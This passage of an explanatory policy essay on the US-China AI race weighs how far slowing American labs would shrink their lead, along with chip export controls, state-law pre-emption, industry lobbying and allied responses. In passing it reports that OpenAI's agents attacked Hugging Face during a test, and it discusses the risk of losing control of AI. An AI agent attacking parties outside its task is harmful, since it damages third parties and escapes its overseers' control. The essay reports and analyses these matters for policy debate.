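| None | 1 month | 14 months |
| Half | 4 months | 28 months |
| All | 7 months | Never |

Nobody knows f, but it is very unlikely to be zero if the estimates of drafting are even roughly right. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American labs' compute or their use of AI for research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. So Sacks is right that slowing down would shrink the lead, but he probably overstates the loss by counting each month of slowing as a full month of lead lost.

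Better defences against copying wouldn't necessarily let America slow down for longer. If they doubled the lead to 14 months but also cut f from a half to zero, China would still catch up after 28 months, because each month of slowing would shorten the lead by twice as much.

On these figures, meeting Amodei's target would use up a lot of America's lead. If f is a half, delaying dangerous AI by 12 months would use up six months of lead, which is almost all that America has. A 24-month delay would use up 12 months, which is possible only if America first gets the longer lead that Anthropic asked for in May.

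Even that might not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk from superintelligence very small will take many years of slower development. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to get a deal. He thinks America should resume only if that fails and Beijing seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is, and estimates of how far China lags can't settle that. If Lifland is right, a few months would still help, because researchers could at least fix the faults they already know about.

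Alexander thinks China plans to accept being a year or two behind on models and to get ahead in using them in factories, robots and weapons. If that works, America has less time to slow down for safety than its lead in models would imply. But American labs can slow down on new models while companies and armed forces keep putting existing ones to use, including in factories and drones.

### Would anybody spend it?

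Several American companies share the lead over China. If the best American lab is seven months ahead of China but one month ahead of the next American lab, slowing down alone would lose it first place after a month, long before China caught up. In the Armstrong model, a close race makes developers careless whatever country they are in. So a wider lead over China could leave the competitive pressure among American companies almost unchanged, and they might use the extra time to compete for customers.

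Amodei proposes regulation that would slow all the American labs together. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within a weekend, although Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already disagreed. Sinha notes that none of the three said how much slower progress should be, so their endorsements don't commit them to any particular slowdown. He also reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called Trump and stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself, because they thought it would entrench the top three labs. Trump also rejected Amodei's proposal, so for now any slowdown by American companies would have to be voluntary.

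Sacks says the two leading labs can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the risk of being sued already gives them a reason to keep their AI from causing harm. That incentive works when a faulty product hurts the people who buy it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which wasn't the customer in that test. A lawsuit can make OpenAI pay afterwards, but it can do little about an accident that causes more damage than any company could pay for. These limits are a good argument for a law that applies to everyone.

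Anthropic would also gain commercially from several parts of the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei published the essay, his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, claiming a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. If everyone slows down, the leading company's rivals have less chance to pass it. Certification could make it harder for newcomers to catch up, and chip controls hold back cheap Chinese competitors.

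Some evidence counts against the view that Anthropic's motive is purely selfish. Its proposed rules would exempt small developers, and it has been hurt by government action as well as asking for it. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He adds that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic makes other companies race too, even if it also persuades some of them to copy its safety practices. Karpf accepts that the commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason for the government to choose the rules and employ the inspectors, but it isn't evidence for or against slowing down.

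### The Manhattan Trap

Like Aschenbrenner and other advocates of racing, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But they argue that a race would then be self-defeating.

The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If it improved gradually, other countries would keep up or intervene. But a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack before its rival finished building the AI. Katzke and Futerman think America could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or still thought they could win.

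America probably couldn't hide a project that needed enormous data centres, and it may already be relying on China's leaders not to believe in superintelligence. Alexander thinks they don't really believe in it, because otherwise they wouldn't be so relaxed about being a year or two behind. But Amodei wants to persuade Beijing to agree to limits, which means convincing it that AI could become extremely powerful. If he succeeds, China will also understand what it stands to lose.

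A wide American lead is meant to take away China's hope of winning the race, but without that hope China has less reason to hold back from attacking. So the same lead that gives American engineers time to be careful could give China a reason to attack. The danger is greatest if America is far ahead and still moving towards superintelligence.

America would also have to keep control of its AI, and then stop the people who controlled it from taking power at home. Suppose it had an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three disasters. Its chance of avoiding all of them would be

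0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

If it used its lead to raise the chance of keeping control to 95%, the total would rise to about 61%. This would be a large improvement, but the other two dangers would remain. These figures are invented. Extra time might also reduce the danger at home if Congress used it to pass laws against AI-assisted coups.

Katzke and Futerman don't object to every American lead, because they say a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Better factories, chips and cyber defences would give Beijing less reason to attack than a project meant to end its nuclear deterrent. But Anthropic wants a "commanding lead" at the point when it expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Even if it intends to be careful with that lead, Chinese leaders have to judge what America could do with it.

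### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating them with AI. They could begin with spies and cyberattacks on training runs, then bomb data centres if those failed. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expected sabotage, none would seriously attempt to dominate the others. America could then never build an overwhelming lead in peacetime, but the same threat might force everyone to be cautious without a treaty.

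There are good reasons to doubt that this would work, because a government has to know when its rival is close. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. A government could easily sabotage its rival too late, or start a war by attacking a data centre that was only running an ordinary chatbot.

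The damage may also be temporary. A hack that ruins a training run might set a lab back a month. China would need seven such hacks to erase a seven-month lead, and 24 to erase a 24-month lead. A wide lead therefore protects America against minor sabotage but may tempt an enemy to do something much more destructive.

Bombing American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, so the threat to do it may not be believable. Katzke and Futerman answer that if a government thought the alternative was permanent defeat, it might still risk a limited cyber or conventional attack and hope that America would not respond with nuclear weapons. A March 2025 report from FP Analytics, which Bauschard cites, warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

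Sabotage is hard to do well, so I would not count on it to keep the peace. But that doesn't make it unlikely, because frightened governments have often attacked with poor information. A leader that slows down also gives its rival longer to prepare an attack, unless the rival can see that the leader has slowed and believes it will stay slow.

### How the plan looks from Beijing

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Amodei presents chip controls as a way to gain time to make AI safer. But the state-run *Global Times*, quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused him of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of AI governance.

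The *Global Times*'s reading isn't absurd, though the paper has its own reasons to interpret an American proposal in the worst way. Amodei says America should slow down only as far as it can while staying ahead. A Chinese official who takes him at his word is being asked to accept both slower progress and permanent second place. Countries outside the rivalry, such as India, may object too, because they can't easily catch up under rules meant to stop China from doing so.

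American progress is alarming to China even without the controls. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic quotes this to show how important the American lead is, but the same alarm might lead Beijing to spend more on its own AI.

Sinha describes a game-theory paper by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that helps explain the disagreement. It models a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the size of the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control, and their doubts about whether the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but not trust each other. In the fourth outcome, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses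 and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Amodei expects China to behave like this laggard. Sinha says that in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips, yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing.

That is a fair complaint about the essay's priorities, but it doesn't make chip controls useless. A country that is behind may want to catch up quickly but have too few chips to do so. The controls can therefore let America slow down for some months without China's consent. But they are also likely to make that consent harder to get, which would matter a great deal if making AI safe takes years.

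Anthropic thinks a large lead would also give China more reason to bargain with America. Lifland would rather pause first, partly to show Beijing that America is serious about the danger. Anthropic's approach keeps America safer if China refuses to cooperate, but a pause would be much better evidence that America wants limits for both sides and not just a longer lead. Sharing what went wrong at Hugging Face would be easier than either, because America wouldn't have to give up any chips or months of its lead.

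## How has the comparison shaped American policy?

Two American presidents have made policy on the assumption that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. Joe Biden tried to slow China by cutting off its supply of advanced chips. Donald Trump kept most of those controls but agreed to sell China some of the chips, and he has tried to remove rules that might slow American labs.

### The first chip controls

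For years the American government sought only to keep China a couple of generations behind in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". The government imposed the first broad export controls three weeks later.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its export controls limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The US government also cited concerns about weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*.

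The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed down the data exchange on its best chips and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the data-exchange test and relied on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

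TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each calculation

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. So did some weaker chips with high performance for their size, because a company could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the rule's separate limit of 2,400.

The chip controls make more sense as a response to fears of Chinese military power than to fears of repression. Building the best hacking models takes large numbers of advanced chips, but Chinese police carried out mass surveillance with 2010s facial recognition.

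In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration extended the controls to most of the world through the "diffusion rule". Close allies could buy chips freely, while most other countries could each buy the equivalent of about 50,000 top Nvidia chips over three years. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. Nvidia called it an "anti-China" measure in name only. The rule would have made it harder for China to get chips through third countries, but it would also have restricted many countries that had never passed chips on to China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, which had never been enforced. That left countries such as Malaysia without a cap while Chinese labs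 were renting chips there.

### Selling chips to the rival

Trump reversed his policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said China would not get America's best chip, or even its second or third best, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales.

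In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the decision for months, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

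These approvals are very hard to reconcile with the fear behind the controls. A 25% fee doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. If the new chips had doubled China's compute, America's lead would have shrunk by about three months, according to the earlier formula. The same month Trump agreed to the sales, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a smuggling network whose goods included H200s.

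There is a coherent case for selling China the chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. He defines winning the race as having the world run on American technology. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AI is an important but ordinary industry, selling components to a competitor can make sense. But in that case, coming second to China would be a commercial setback, and it would be odd to accept a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of the controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing.

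### The November 2026 rule

Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026, during a scandal involving Nvidia. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and the board had reinstated him by 23 November.

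The official text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. BIS released it on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although Commerce normally handles export controls.

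Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The requirement also applies if a data centre that already has the chips starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company. In H200s, the limit is

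12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Running at about 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about five months to do as many calculations as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and nearly seven years to match the estimate for GPT-5. So the limit is low enough to stop a Chinese lab from training a frontier model in a single rented data centre. Data centres that share work count as one, but a lab could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones. It could use them to run copies of a finished model, though they would be of little use for training a large one.

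The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report what they send. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. The same chips can recommend videos or train a language model, so a data centre's operator has to know what its customers are using them for.

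BIS says Chinese companies could use the computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy, disrupt computer networks and spread disinformation. The restriction on rented chips is consistent with those fears but less consistent with the H200 approvals, since Commerce had been ready to let Tencent own about 200 times as many chips as it may now rent from one data centre without a licence. The rule also formally ends the diffusion rule, including a control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This may change little in practice, because American labs guard the weights of their best closed models. But if the chips are dangerous because of the models they can train, the models are at least as much of a concern.

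Congress may go further. Both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and by 1 December the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader had supported the idea. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The act would make it much harder for a president to allow H200 sales one year and forbid them the next.

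### Do the controls slow China or strengthen it?

Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund argued in a 2025 debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand that the chip controls give America a real advantage. She cited DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who complained that his company's problem was chip bans, not money. He has some reason to exaggerate, because he would like Washington to lift the controls. But Z.ai delayed new models after Washington tightened the rules on rented chips, and it probably wouldn't have done that just to make the controls look harmful.

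*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls have made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. It cites Nvidia's multibillion-dollar charge for unsold H20s as evidence of disruption. The charge shows that the April 2025 decision kept chips from Chinese buyers, but not how much worse Chinese models became.

*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware controls are futile. It uses clues in published code to work out which chips Chinese companies were using, and reports that major companies were still getting restricted ones. They had also trained strong models on weaker chips that they could buy legally, using better software to make up for some of the difference. The paper was right that Chinese engineers would find ways to save compute, but that doesn't mean the controls achieved nothing. Better software helps China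 catch up only until American labs use it too. Suppose America has 16 times as much compute as China, and Chinese engineers learn to train the same models with half the compute, so the effective ratio falls to eight. If they publish the method and American labs copy it, the ratio goes back to 16.

A more serious worry is that the controls help China's chip industry by giving it customers. An October 2025 essay in Phenomenal World argues that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. A panel reported in IST's *How China Builds AI Power* started from the similar premise that the controls are reshaping Chinese AI development but not halting it. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips is consistent with both views.

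But China's big chipmaking programmes began years before the controls. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials pressed companies not to buy them. This is a problem for Lutnick's plan to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips, which requires Beijing to let them buy the chips. It also suggests that dropping the controls would weaken Huawei less than Nvidia claims, because the Chinese government can protect Huawei's market itself.

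The controls probably slow Chinese labs now and give Chinese chipmakers some extra help later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when AI becomes very powerful. People who expect AGI by 2030 should be willing to accept large losses for a few years of delay, while those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy over several decades should worry more about losing the Chinese market and creating a strong rival to Nvidia.

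### Measures against copying

The November rule lists "algorithmic theft" among the dangers, but chip licences do nothing to stop distillation, which needs only accounts and an internet connection. The White House has publicly accused Moonshot of distillation, but American labs have done most of the practical work to prevent it.

On the estimates given earlier, distillation gains China about six months, while halving its compute would set it back about three. Washington has written many more rules about chips than about distillation, partly because shipments are easier to inspect than conversations with a model. But the government could do things the labs can't easily do themselves, such as using intelligence on the front companies that open accounts, blacklisting resellers, and assuring competing labs that they can share information without breaking competition law.

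Strict identity checks on customers would make distillation harder, but they would hinder the administration's plan to spread American AI around the world. A lab that wants to copy an American model could get access through any foreign reseller. If the checks are too burdensome, though, honest customers in Jakarta or São Paulo may prefer a Chinese model they can simply download.

### Winning the race

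The Trump administration set out its strategy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its first line says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for faster construction of data centres and power supplies, more government use of AI (especially by the Pentagon), fewer regulations and more exports of American technology. It also addresses safety by supporting research into making AI easier to understand and control.

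Expanding data centres and electricity supply was an obvious response to the fear of falling behind, although America already had far more compute than China. Deregulation was a less obvious response, because Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order and there was little other federal law on frontier AI to repeal.

The plan also affected the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when it came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant in one meeting said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it shows how talk of a race can weaken the people in a rival country who most want to slow down.

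### The fight over state laws

With so little federal law to remove, the administration and its allies in Congress turned to state laws. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years by threatening to withhold federal money. In the Senate, 99 senators voted to remove the proposal from the budget bill (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against federal attempts to override state AI laws (pre-emption).

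Trump tried again in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to ban states from regulating how companies develop AI. Sacks said the different state laws "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

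Sacks would be right only if the state laws slowed American labs a great deal. Suppose all 50 states passed their own laws and complying with each took 0.1% of a lab's resources. If losing that 5% had the same effect as losing 5% of its compute, the lab would fall back by only eight to 16 days, on Scott Alexander's earlier estimate. A law that let one state block a release for months could delay a lab more. But most of the state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which is unlikely to end America's lead.

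A better argument for pre-emption has nothing to do with China. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says conflicting state rules are especially hard on small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company could comply much more easily with one national standard, and that standard could be strict.

A draft bill from June 2026 tried to combine the two. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed to stop states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest labs would have to publish safety plans and pay independent auditors to check their compliance every six months. A lab that broke the rules could be fined $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia,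 a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. By May, little had come of the executive order, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Justice Department had set up its task force, but Commerce had not finished its list of burdensome state laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

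The administration has still had some effect on state AI laws without a federal statute. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. Other states may decide that a strict law isn't worth a fight with the federal government.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will soon take control. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte. Her version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one and would require labs to disclose and audit work on AI that builds its own successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they would need four more votes to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature.

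### Trump on slowing down

Trump has talked about AI guardrails in several ways since Amodei called for slower progress in an essay on 12 September 2026. Two days later, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Boak (2026) reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* that he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy.

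Two weeks later he told *Time* magazine that the guardrail was the Justice Department and the FBI, and that companies should police themselves. That guardrail might work against a company that deliberately committed a crime. But prosecutors usually have to prove that somebody meant to break the law or was extremely careless, and an accident can do enormous damage without meeting that test.

In the same interview, Trump used China to argue for building data centres. He said that if America didn't build them, somebody else would, and that China wanted all of them (News, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026). But if a town in Ohio turns down a data centre, the company is more likely to build it in Texas or Finland than in China. American export controls are also supposed to keep the best American chips out of China.

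In November, just after the Democrats' victory, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Donald Trump whether America should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as regulations didn't put America in "a deep second position". He also said China had no such restrictions.

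China does restrict AI, though its rules mostly govern what the public sees. Trump's condition would also be easy to meet, because a testing law would probably shorten American labs' lead by only days or weeks. If Trump means what he said, he could sign a law like Trahan's without giving up on winning the race.

His administration has already intervened against one lab, suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. In May it was considering requiring government approval before some frontier models are released, which Kevin Hassett, his economic adviser, compared to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. So the administration is willing to restrain an AI company, but prefers to make the decision itself. An order against a single model is faster than a law, but other labs can't tell what they have to do to avoid such an order, and a president could use one against a company he dislikes.

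### Who gains from the China argument

American companies have invoked China for nearly a decade to argue for policies that would help them. Transformer's history of this lobbying draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. The table gives examples.

| Company | What it wanted | Its argument about China |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (then Facebook), 2018 | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition | Restrictions would put American firms behind Chinese ones |
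| Scale AI, a data company | More military use of AI | China was spending three times as much as America |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More data centres, more government customers and looser copyright rules | American AI must prevail over the CCP's |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Freedom to export chips | America wins by sharing its technology |
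| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China could surpass America if it built powerful AI first |

OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal. In May 2025 Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senators from both parties talked about beating China at the same hearing, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Altman was saying that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

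It is hard to know how much this lobbying changed. SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated reason was that it judged models by size and cost instead of how people used them. A political group started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Much of the industry also wanted the ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted overwhelmingly against it.

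Companies also have conflicting interests in the argument over China. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them. Both can cite American leadership to argue for the policies they want. Labs that build models may benefit from both chip controls and light regulation at home, though Anthropic has asked for more regulation.

People move between these companies and the government. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, is now Anthropic's head of national security. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. They may have taken these jobs because of what they already believed, so the moves don't show that money changed their opinions. But officials and companies who share views and contacts may not notice that they have never tested an assumption.

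Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies know things about their models that the public doesn't, but they know much less about what Xi Jinping intends to do with AI. The companies in the table were also not neutral judges of his intentions.

A company with a commercial interest in warning about China can still be right. But if OpenAI would have mentioned China 30 times whatever Beijing was doing, its submission is almost no evidence of either danger or safety. The evidence that Chinese police use AI to suppress protests came from economists with no commercial interest in the conclusion.

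Critics can have ties of their own. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also funded two of the research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls. Transformer discloses this, and its article criticises the race story that those groups helped to spread, so the funding doesn't seem to have determined its conclusions. Checking a claim against evidence that its author doesn't control makes more sense than judging it by the author's ties. For chip controls, that evidence includes how many chips reach China, how quickly Huawei's output grows, and what Chinese labs do when they can't rent chips.

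## How has the comparison shaped policy in Europe, Britain and other allies?

American policy assumes that an American lead would be good for Americans, but it might not be as good for Dutch or Canadian people, who can't vote for the president who decides how to use it. The allies depend heavily on foreign technology. The EU says companies from outside the bloc provide over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). European and Canadian AI companies compete with American and Chinese ones, and either the United States or China could cut off something the allies need.

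The earlier comparison of racing and caution gave an American-led outcome a value of 1. Let an ally value it at w instead, and a Chinese-led outcome at v as before. With the same invented figures, racing is worth 0.72w + 0.08v and caution 0.63w + 0.27v, so racing is the better choice only if

v < 0.47w

An American and a Canadian who both value a Chinese-led outcome at 0.4 can still favor different policies if they value an American-led outcome, w, differently. The American, for whom w is 1, should choose racing. If w is only 0.7 for the Canadian, perhaps because he expects Washington to use AI against Canada in trade disputes, the threshold falls to 0.33, below 0.4, and he should choose caution.

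### Europe delays its rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law known as the omnibus, in force since July 2026, postpones them to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start in August 2028.

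The European Commission's main official reason for proposing the delay in November 2025 was unfinished preparation, rather than China or America. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some member states hadn't yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The broader argument for loosening the EU's digital rules was competition. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind both the United States and China in advanced technology. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. Draghi called for a pause in its high-risk rules that September.

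America also put direct pressure on Brussels. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and complained that these rules spared Chinese companies. The Commission denied giving in to him. Outsiders cannot tell how much the threat mattered, but America played a larger part in the debate than China did, both as a competitor and as a source of pressure.

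The delay also does little to help Europe catch up with either country. A bank that has until December 2027 to document its loan-scoring system may save money, but it will probably still run the system on an American model. The omnibus left in place the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and address people's worries about frontier AI much more directly.

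### Britain sides with Washington

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI that is inclusive, safe and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. It denied that it was following Washington, and it didn't cite a Chinese lead as a reason. A few days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).

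Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared driving AI companies away. The government still hadn't introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. The wish to stay close to the United States seems to have influenced British policy here more than any judgement about China did.

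### Where DeepSeek sends the data

Allied governments acted against Chinese AI soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

| Place | Date | What the authorities did | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about what it collected |
| Taiwan | From January 2025 | Banned it from government agencies | Information could leak to China |
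| Australia | February 2025 | Banned it from government devices | An unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Suspended new downloads for about ten weeks | Breaches of privacy law |
| Germany | June 2025 | Berlin's data regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Unlawful transfer of data to China |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Banned it from state institutions | The Chinese state could demand users' data |

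These decisions are mostly about where users' data goes. Governments didn't need to take a view on superintelligence or on who should lead in AI, and the models' weak safeguards against misuse played little part in them. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own computers in Munich sends no data to China, so the main objection doesn't apply, although the model still has a political slant.

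American services have raised similar concerns. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 over privacy, and American law can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad. But no ally in the table has treated American AI in general as a threat to its government's security. The bans therefore reflect greater distrust of the Chinese state, but they concern a much narrower question than whose AI would be worse for the world.

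### The Netherlands and ASML

The allies' most important contribution to the American strategy has been to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has withheld the licence to export them to China since 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the Biden administration to restrict more equipment. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence to export its better deep-ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology.

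The Dutch government told parliament that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid risky dependencies and preserve the country's technological leadership. It didn't name China, but it had its own reasons to be wary of it, since Dutch intelligence later accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into a defence ministry network in 2023. But Washington could have restricted many of the sales itself, because the machines contain American technology, so the Dutch had to write the rules or let the Americans do it.

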